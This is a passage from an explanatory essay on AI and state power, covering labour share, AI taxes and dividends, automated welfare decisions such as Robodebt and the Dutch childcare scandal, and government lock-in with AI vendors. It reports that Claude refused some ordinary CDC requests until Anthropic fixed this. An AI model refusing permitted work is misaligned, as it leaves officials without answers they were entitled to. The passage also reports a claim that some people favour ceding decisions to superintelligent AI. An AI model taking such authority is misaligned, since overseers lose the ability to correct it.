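| 0.1 | 3.5% | 88% |

With a labour share of 0.6, roughly that of a rich country in the late twentieth century, the strike would be an economic disaster that few governments could ignore for long. With a share of 0.1, it would be about as bad as an ordinary recession, and almost nine in ten workers would have to join to do as much damage as the strike would at 0.6.

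The formula wrongly treats all workers as interchangeable. A few hundred air traffic controllers can ground a country's flights, although their wages are a tiny part of national income. Automation could increase the leverage of the few workers companies still need, such as the technicians who keep a data centre running. But those workers would probably be well paid, and might not strike on behalf of everyone else.

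The formula also assumes that machines can easily stand in for people. If the labour share is 0.1 and 90% of workers stop working, output falls by 21%. In a version of the formula where machines replace workers half as easily, it falls by 47%. So a low labour share doesn't by itself prove that workers are dispensable. The formula can also overstate the loss from a strike, because it keeps capital fixed. An employer with suitable AI systems could rent more computing power for the length of the strike.

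People without jobs can't strike, and those who strike go without wages. The formula leaves out these limits and the political effects of a strike, which can win public sympathy or bring down a government long before the economic damage becomes serious. The table is best read as a measure of economic harm, which is only part of workers' leverage.

### Revolt and the right to vote

Rulers may still fear people who have become less useful to them. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution. A promise of higher wages or poor relief doesn't satisfy the poor if the rich keep all the power, because the poor know the rich can take these benefits back once the danger of revolution has passed. The vote lets the poor defend the benefits even then.

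The simplest version of their model compares two shares. Suppose the rich hold a share θ of national income, and a revolt would destroy a share μ. If the poor do nothing, they have 1 − θ. If they revolt and win, they take everything that is left, which is 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays when

1 − μ > 1 − θ, or simply θ > μ

If the rich hold 60% of income and a revolt would destroy 30% of all income, the poor can raise their income from 40% to 70% of the original total by revolting successfully and taking what remains. AI could strengthen the motive to revolt by moving income to the owners of capital. If the rich held 90%, a successful revolt would raise the income of the poor from 10% to 70% of the original total.

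But the simple version assumes that a revolt always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p and leaves the poor with nothing when it fails, it pays only when p × (1 − μ) > 1 − θ. Take the first society and let p be 0.7. The poor can expect 0.7 × 70 = 49 from revolting, which is more than the 40 they have. Now suppose that AI raises the share of the rich to 90% while surveillance and armed drones reduce p to 0.1. The poor can expect only 7, which is less than their remaining 10. They have far more to gain from winning than before, but it no longer makes sense to try. (With p above about 0.14 it would still make sense, so the result depends on whether the odds fall faster than the incomes of the poor.)

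These numbers are invented, but military technology has shifted this balance before. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, using chariots. Iron was cheaper, so ordinary people could form large armies, and power became less concentrated. Drones that need no soldiers could reverse this. Drago and Laine therefore doubt that future autocrats would have to share their wealth as Oman's sultan did. Even a ruler who did share it could stop once the threat had gone.

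Acemoglu and Robinson's account fits some of the history well. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* that English constituencies close to the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of reform, shortly before Parliament extended the vote. But fear of revolt doesn't explain well why women were given the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that much of the elite also benefited from extending the vote, because having more voters made politicians compete by offering public services, such as sewers for growing cities, instead of favours to a few.

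Today's democracies have already extended the vote, so the worry is that elites could take it back or make it meaningless. The model partly supports this worry because it treats the vote as a concession to people who could otherwise use force. But it leaves out courts, habit and the many rich people who believe in democracy, so it can't be used to predict how long those would last if nobody had to fear the public.

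### How far this is from happening

In the third quarter of 2025, workers received 53.8% of the output of American business outside farming, the lowest share since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began its records in 1947. Most of the fall came before companies were using AI much. The International Labour Organization estimates that the worldwide labour share fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, to about 52%. At that rate it would take more than 500 years to reach the 10% in the last row of the strike table, so expecting 10% within decades means assuming that AI will make the share fall much faster.

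Governments still live mostly on taxing people. In OECD countries, income taxes on individuals and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue, and taxes on spending supply much of the rest. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching these figures, and would see the curse taking hold when rich countries' budgets start to resemble those of Norway or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75% of its revenue from oil. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes brought in more than four fifths of federal revenue in 2025, and corporate tax less than a tenth. (Some of that individual income tax falls on investments, so the share that comes from work is somewhat smaller.)

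The evidence on whether AI is reducing employment is mixed. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, while total employment there shows no clear fall, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and young people in Canada also had more trouble finding jobs that AI hardly affects. AI may therefore be making it harder to start a career in some occupations, but that is far from enough to free a government from its dependence on workers.

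### Taxing AI

If the labour share did collapse, governments would have to find other revenue. Irwin and colleagues take a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income:

(1 − a) / (1 + ε × (1 − a))

Here 1 − a is the labour share again, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of national income with a labour share of 0.6, but less than 10% with a labour share of 0.1. At the lower share, no tax rate on wages could pay for a modern welfare state.

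Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. With a 10% tax, the government would collect 10 cents when a customer's use costs $1. Governments would tax AI where people use it, so countries without data centres or AI companies would receive money too. Cloud companies, which run the models, would check that AI companies report the right number of tokens. If those checks failed, the government could charge a standard rate based on average use or inspect the model directly.

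A tax on tokens has practical difficulties. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so a single rate would be unfair to some speakers. A company that runs a freely available model on its own computers has no supplier to count its tokens, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They also want to tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so an accounting firm that replaces its staff with AI would pay nothing on that use. The tax could still raise money, but it would do little to remove the advantage that companies gain from replacing workers, and removing that advantage is one of the main arguments for taxing automation.

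Higher taxes on profits or capital gains would reach that firm's owners, and tax authorities already know how to collect them. But these taxes are easier to avoid, since a multinational can move its software and patents to a country with lower taxes. Drago and Laine add that governments compete, so each may fear falling behind if it taxes AI heavily to support its people.

A tax on AI can replace lost revenue without restoring citizens' leverage over the government. The government would depend on a few large companies instead of millions of workers, and those companies would be in a good position to bargain. A tax on AI tokens would also do little to make citizens feel like taxpayers. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) argues that people make fewer demands when a tax is hidden in prices. Most people would never see a tax on AI tokens on a bill. These are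 reasons to combine AI taxes with other measures rather than reject them, since a government with no money can't do much for its citizens.

### Dividends and dependence

A government could also give citizens a share of the income from AI by buying stakes in AI companies and paying everyone a dividend. Alaska has paid a similar dividend since 1982 from a state fund that invests part of its oil revenue. Every resident receives the same amount each year, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Unlike owning oil fields, owning part of an AI company means the government loses money when it regulates that company strictly.

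People who live on such payments may also become more dependent on the state. A worker who offends the government can still earn a living from a private employer, but someone whose only income is a payment the government controls could lose all of it. In the exit and voice game, this would make voice riskier and leave people with no exit.

Something like this happened in Venezuela, an oil state. After more than three million people signed petitions to remove President Hugo Chávez, their names became public, and his supporters turned them into a searchable database. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and colleagues, 2011) found that the signers' earnings then fell by about 5% and that they became less likely to have a job.

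But dependence on the state can make people more active in politics. Andrea Campbell showed in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, helped turn older people from one of the least politically active age groups into one of the most active. The programme gave them an income, free time and a common interest to defend. Poorer pensioners, who depend on it most, were especially likely to take part in politics when politicians threatened to cut it.

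The difference is probably that an American official can't stop a pension because of how someone votes. Everyone who meets the conditions gets the money, and a court will enforce the claim. An AI dividend would be safest if it had the same features and paid everyone the same amount, so that the government couldn't use it to reward its supporters.

Alaska shows both the strength and the limits of this protection. In 1999 more than 80% of Alaskan voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on the state government, which suggests that they regarded the money as theirs. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled that he was entitled to do so. A constitution could guarantee the payment, or the government could give people their own shares, which no annual budget could cut. Some people would soon sell those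 shares, though, and a ban on selling them would work only while citizens had enough power to make the government respect their ownership.

Drago and Laine would prefer to keep people economically useful by developing technology that helps them work instead of replacing them. This would protect citizens' leverage directly, so they would depend less on the government's goodwill. It may be the hardest remedy to carry out, because a company that can save money by replacing its staff has little reason to choose technology that helps them work.

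## What happens when officials hand decisions to AI

A state that depends less on its people's work may also need fewer staff. Many of its staff make judgements, such as whether a claimant counts as disabled or whether to accept a late form. Administrative discretion is an official's freedom to judge how a rule applies to a person's case. Citizens can argue with an official who has this discretion, or complain to a superior. If an AI system makes the decision, citizens may keep the same formal rights but find it much harder to reach anyone who can change the result.

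### From a summary to an automatic decision

Officials usually hand over a decision gradually. An office that awards housing benefit might start by having an AI system summarise each application. The caseworker still decides, though she may never learn that the summary left out a letter from the claimant's doctor. Later the system recommends an amount, and she has to explain a number she did not work out. Then the office lets the recommendation take effect unless she writes a justification for changing it, and writing one puts her behind on her other cases. Eventually the system pays or refuses claims by itself, and staff see only the cases in which someone complains.

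| What the AI does | Who can still change the outcome | Who can explain it | Whom a citizen can hold responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the file | The caseworker | The caseworker, except for what the summary left out | The caseworker and the agency |
| Recommends a decision | The caseworker, if she has time to check | The caseworker in part, the system's designers in part | The caseworker and the agency, though each may blame the system |
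| Sets the default | A caseworker willing to justify an exception | Mostly the designers | The agency, since the caseworker only let the default stand |
| Decides automatically | An appeals officer or a court, after a complaint | The designers, if anyone | The agency and its minister |

The law usually makes the agency responsible in every row. But by the last row, the people a citizen can blame know very little about the decision, and the designers who know how the system works know nothing about the citizen.

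*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes much the same change over thirty years at the Dutch office for student grants. Its officials once knew many students personally and had enormous discretion, which they did not always use well. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each assessment, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected.

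Discretion had moved to the system's designers, because they had to settle what vague words in the law meant before a computer could apply them. For example, they built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into the software, and a court later rejected that reading. A designer who misreads a rule harms everyone it covers, not just the people on one caseworker's list. Bovens and Zouridis therefore see the designers' power mainly as a problem of political control, since unelected people are in effect writing rules.

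Their account needs some adjustment for present-day AI. With the older systems, an auditor could find the designers' reading of the travel rules in the code. Nobody writes down the rules by which a language model weighs a doctor's letter, so even its designers may be unable to explain a refusal. But the older systems could not take into account anything their designers had left out. After the Netherlands automated its speeding fines, for example, drivers no longer got a reduction if they could prove that a traffic sign had been missing. A language model could at least consider the missing sign.

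### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, worked mainly by averaging people's incomes and did not use AI in the present sense. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's data showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The system spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Anyone who could not explain the difference got a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

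Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights on benefits. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rate), the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights. The person would be billed A$5,850 in total, although they owed nothing.

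Officials had long compared the same two sets of data, but only to decide which files to check. They checked about 20,000 a year and asked employers for details before raising a debt. Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week and made recipients prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces part of the official inquiry's report. Pilots had shown that only about 40% of people would make contact. By January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

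The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the judgment that approved the final settlement (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*). Two mothers who took part in the legal action had sons who died by suicide after receiving notices (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*).

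Averaging continued for more than four years, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might be unlawful. The proposal put to the cabinet falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Tribunal members repeatedly threw out debts on appeal because an average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish such rulings. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had, and ministers cited this as proof that the scheme was lawful. A law firm's draft advice of August 2018 said it was not lawful, but the department never had the advice finalised.

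Two lawsuits ended the practice. In the first, the government recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. In the second, it conceded that averaging was unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). A class action followed. The judge who approved its first settlement, for A$112 million, saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was illegal, and preferred to assume "a stuff-up" over a conspiracy, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The inquiry then found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the missing legal basis, according to its preface, which APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. According to Services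 Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments that require an individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

Garbutt-Young puts the cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no right to. The scheme was part of a plan to save A$1.7 billion, but it still lost money.

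Most of the blame belongs to policy. Ministers wanted savings, officials wanted to please them, and staff could have calculated the same false averages by hand. But automation meant that staff time no longer limited how many people the department could pursue. It also hid a change in the law. To make averaging legal, the government would have had to ask Parliament to change, retrospectively, the basis on which people had received benefits, and the inquiry thought this would certainly have met opposition. Instead, the government introduced the new rule through software, without a vote. The inquiry called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

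### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people did remain involved. The tax authorities paid parents part of the cost of childcare and enforced the rules very harshly. Parents who missed a signature or didn't pay their full share of the cost could have to repay everything. For example, a parent who received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of their own share might have to return the full €10,000 at once.

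In 2013 the authorities added a self-learning model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them, but the official handling a case could not see what had produced the score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authorities also had to show that fighting fraud paid for itself, so they had a reason to recover money whether or not an accusation was true.

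The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, and a lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists kept pursuing the matter. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, then reversed its position. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later, more than seven years after the model's introduction. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 people as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on putting things right, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. The government hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027.

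The figure of 43,753 covers victims of the whole policy, not only people harmed by the model. Amnesty International doesn't attribute all of the harm to the model either. Officials also accused whole groups of parents of fraud because of the childcare agency they used. An unbiased model wouldn't have singled out foreigners, but it would still have exposed people to ruin over trivial mistakes.

The consequences of a wrong score matter at least as much as how often it is wrong. Amnesty found that 90% of the cases opened because of one Danish fraud model turned out not to be fraud, according to Fortune (2024). If 1% of all recipients were cheating, a model that was right about 10% of its suspects would still be ten times better than picking names at random. Such a model may be worth using if suspects only face a quick address check, but not if they lose their rent money.

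### Whether human review works

After such scandals, governments often promise that a person will check every decision. Whether that reduces errors depends on the reviewer's mistakes as well as the machine's. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

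e × d > (1 − e) × f

If 20% of an AI system's recommendations are wrong in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong ones and changes 3% of the right ones to wrong ones removes 100 errors and adds 24. If the system improves until only 5% of its recommendations are wrong, the same reviewer removes 25 errors and adds about 29. So as the system gets better, its reviewers have to be more skilled to reduce errors overall.

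Experiments suggest that the worry about officials handing decisions to AI is realistic. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They found that people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks.

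One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants decided on teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people can defer too much to both.

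The second experiment also found that people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority, regardless of its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, they may become less alert as memories of it fade.

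Language models may be harder to check, because they give fluent reasons even when they are wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, the doctors given errors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Good advice may have raised the others' score, so the gap doesn't show how much harm the errors did by themselves. The study was small and tested doctors rather than benefits officers. But a benefits officer with a full queue probably has less time per case and less expertise than these doctors, so there is little reason to expect her to do better.

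Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and reached a more radical conclusion. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight most of these policies require, and that requiring it makes matters worse by giving bad systems legitimacy. An agency can buy a doubtful model, have an official approve its output, and blame the official when something goes wrong. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before they start.

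Green is right that a signature proves nothing. But it is less clear how human review compares with no review at all, because a caseworker who is bad at spotting single errors can still notice that hundreds of debts look absurd and tell a journalist or a union. Agencies could also test their reviewers, which few of the policies require. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them, and a benefits office could similarly put files with known mistakes into its caseworkers' queues. If the caseworkers caught only a fifth of the mistakes, the office would know that their review was mostly a formality.

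### Rules, tenders and consultations

Governments have announced uses of AI that are more ambitious than any that researchers have measured. In July 2025 the Washington Post described a presentation by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, about an AI tool meant to review some 200,000 federal rules and help abolish half of them. According to the presentation, the housing department had used the tool to decide on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had made several errors about the law. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the transport department planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer had told staff the rules needed only to be "good enough". The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

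Drafting is close to the top of the table, since officials can still rewrite the text. But the draft stands unless someone changes it, and if the aim is to produce rules in weeks, few people will have time to question a choice buried in a definition. The duty to answer serious objections from the public offers some protection, but that protection would weaken if AI also read the comments and wrote the answers.

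Albania went furthest in its announcements. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement, and promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. The government did not say at the announcement how people would supervise it. A decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so citizens could hold the same person to account as before. Ending bribery in tenders would be a real gain, but the announcement is not evidence that it has happened. In December 2025 a court put the head of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of tenders. The allegations concerned people rather than the software, but they show why the honesty of those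 who control such a system still matters.

Britain has published actual results for a more modest task, sorting responses to public consultations into themes. In 2025 a government-built tool called Consult processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the government reported that the tool's themes were nearly identical to those officials had found. Consult later sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The widely quoted saving of 75,000 working days a year is an estimate of what the government would save if all departments used the tool.

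Sorting responses by theme is a good way to show how many people made each point, but it is less suited to finding a lone engineer's warning that a proposal won't work. Officials who read the letters themselves might notice that warning, or at least learn something about the people who wrote. It is unclear whether officials with thousands of letters and a deadline did either in practice.

Many officials already use AI routinely. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) reports that in a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64% of American federal employees said they used an AI application daily or several times a week. But in a 2025 survey of Californians, only 4% said AI had significantly improved their access to government services, while 37% didn't know.

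### What automation does well

Human discretion can be very unfair. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombians in Miami had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. A computer system would normally give two identical applications the same answer, though language models can be less consistent because small changes in wording sometimes change their output. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on comparable agencies, which found that decisions became much more legally sound when software fully supported them.

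Automation can also reduce petty corruption, because an official who can't alter a payment can't demand a share of it. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar reported a randomised trial of biometric payment cards in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, covering about 19 million people. In a public work programme, the cards reduced the money lost between the government and the workers by about 41%, and workers got paid sooner. However, the cards did not change who decided whether someone was entitled to payment.

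In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day with Microsoft's AI assistant, but a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that such savings made staff more productive. Faster answers still help citizens a good deal if they are right, and most benefit decisions are routine. If an office automated simple approvals and had staff handle refusals, most applicants would get faster answers, and the harm from errors would mostly be limited to payments the office should not have made.

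### The dispute over ceding decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

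The companies compete with one another, so their statements are weak evidence of what any of them would do. Amodei's distinction is sensible, but it is hardest to draw in public administration. Calculating one person's overpayment is a task, but Robodebt did this for hundreds of thousands of people using a rule that Parliament had not approved, which created a new welfare policy. A government could hand over thousands of tasks in this way without deciding that AI should govern. It would make more sense to ask who chose the rule, and whether voters or their representatives can find out and change it.

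### Explanation and appeal

With some exceptions, European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An agency might try to avoid this by having an official approve whatever the system recommends. The European Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision about them.

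The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended similar protections for Australia: a clear path to review, explanations in plain language, published algorithms, and a body to audit automated decisions. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says none of this had happened by April 2026. It also says that under some current programmes, a reviewer who finds a decision wrong can only order a new assessment by the same system. That would make the right of appeal worth very little, because the reviewer could not change the outcome.

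People also have to know that there is a decision to appeal against. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that a major European city investigated hundreds of welfare recipients a year because of an automated risk score, and that few of them realised it. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the system had calculated a debt, so recipients could hardly tell a tribunal what was wrong with the calculation.

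When people know their rights, many use them. Almost 14,000 of the nearly 70,000 Dutch parents who had received a full assessment of their compensation claims objected to the result, according to the Tweede Kamer document. By March 2026, 92 parents had been recognised as victims through an objection, while 14,805 had been recognised through the full assessment that the authorities gave everyone after a quick first test, whether or not they complained. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the first test was meant to be rough and thousands of objections were still open. But it suggests that agencies should recheck decisions, or at least a random sample of them, without waiting for the people affected to appeal.

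Winning in court did not always help either. Dutch judges had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines because it had too few staff. A government that replaced its caseworkers with AI would have even fewer people able to correct mistakes.

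## Government dependence on private AI suppliers

A handful of companies sell most governments access to the AI systems their officials use, and some of these companies also lobby those governments about regulation. An office that replaces its caseworkers with AI therefore depends on the company that supplies the model.

### How a purchase becomes dependence

A supplier gains power over a customer when leaving becomes expensive. Suppose a benefits office pays £1 million a year for an AI system. A rival would charge the same, but moving to it would cost £2 million in retraining, testing and new software. If the office plans four years ahead, it will stay as long as the annual price is below

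rival's price + switching cost / years

which is £1.5 million. If the staff who could do the work without the system have left, moving might cost £6 million, and the supplier could charge up to £2.5 million.

Suppliers know that customers will find it hard to leave, so they compete for new ones with discounts, and an office may pay no more in total than it would if it could switch easily. But a discount doesn't restore the office's ability to refuse changes. If the supplier retires the model and its replacement gives less weight to doctors' letters, an office that can't switch has to accept the change, and so do its claimants.

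American agencies got very large discounts. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google then charged 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents. These prices don't prove that the companies planned to raise them later, since they may simply have wanted publicity and goodwill. But ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had given agencies free security upgrades a few years earlier, and that many then paid for them because switching would have been too costly and disruptive.

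Older evidence also suggests that government buyers have trouble leaving their existing suppliers. Shane Greenstein studied federal purchases of mainframe computers in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measureable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?* (1993). Agencies tended to buy again from their existing supplier, even after Greenstein accounted for other reasons that company might have suited them.

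### What the agreements allow

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Outsiders rarely see such contracts, but a lawsuit revealed how one works. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. Updating a model requires replacing it entirely, and the department can refuse the replacement.

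A supplier has more control when an agency uses the ordinary commercial version of its AI model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing suggests bad intent. Still, for a time the company's safety rules limited which questions public health officials could get Claude to answer.

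In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, for example by making sure they can take their data elsewhere and that prices are clear. The public cannot easily check whether the one-dollar deals include these protections.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of its AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

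Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), supported Anthropic in court and pointed to how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect.

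The Pentagon held that the elected government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces use what they buy. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call for permission whenever it needed an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what will work. This argument is serious because nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to return a call.

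The department could have ended the contract, but on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a security risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

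Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. A day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

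Anthropic lost the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in September, when two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld its exclusion from Pentagon work. The exclusion was made under a 2018 law that covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the two judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

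The laws differ, so both courts could be right about what each law covers. But they also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it was Anthropic's criticism, while the appeals court thought it was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

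If the ruling stands, the government will have great power over its suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that almost any software company can send updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and that either ability could now make it count as a security risk. The article advises contractors, who have reason to focus on the worst case, but the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, gave a similar warning. A supplier might then hesitate to criticise the government or to refuse a use it thought dangerous.

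### How hard it was to remove Claude

Some agencies dropped Claude almost at once. On the day of Trump's order, GSA announced that it was suspending Anthropic's models on USAi, a shared platform it runs where officials can choose between several companies' models. The Treasury took about a week to drop Claude.

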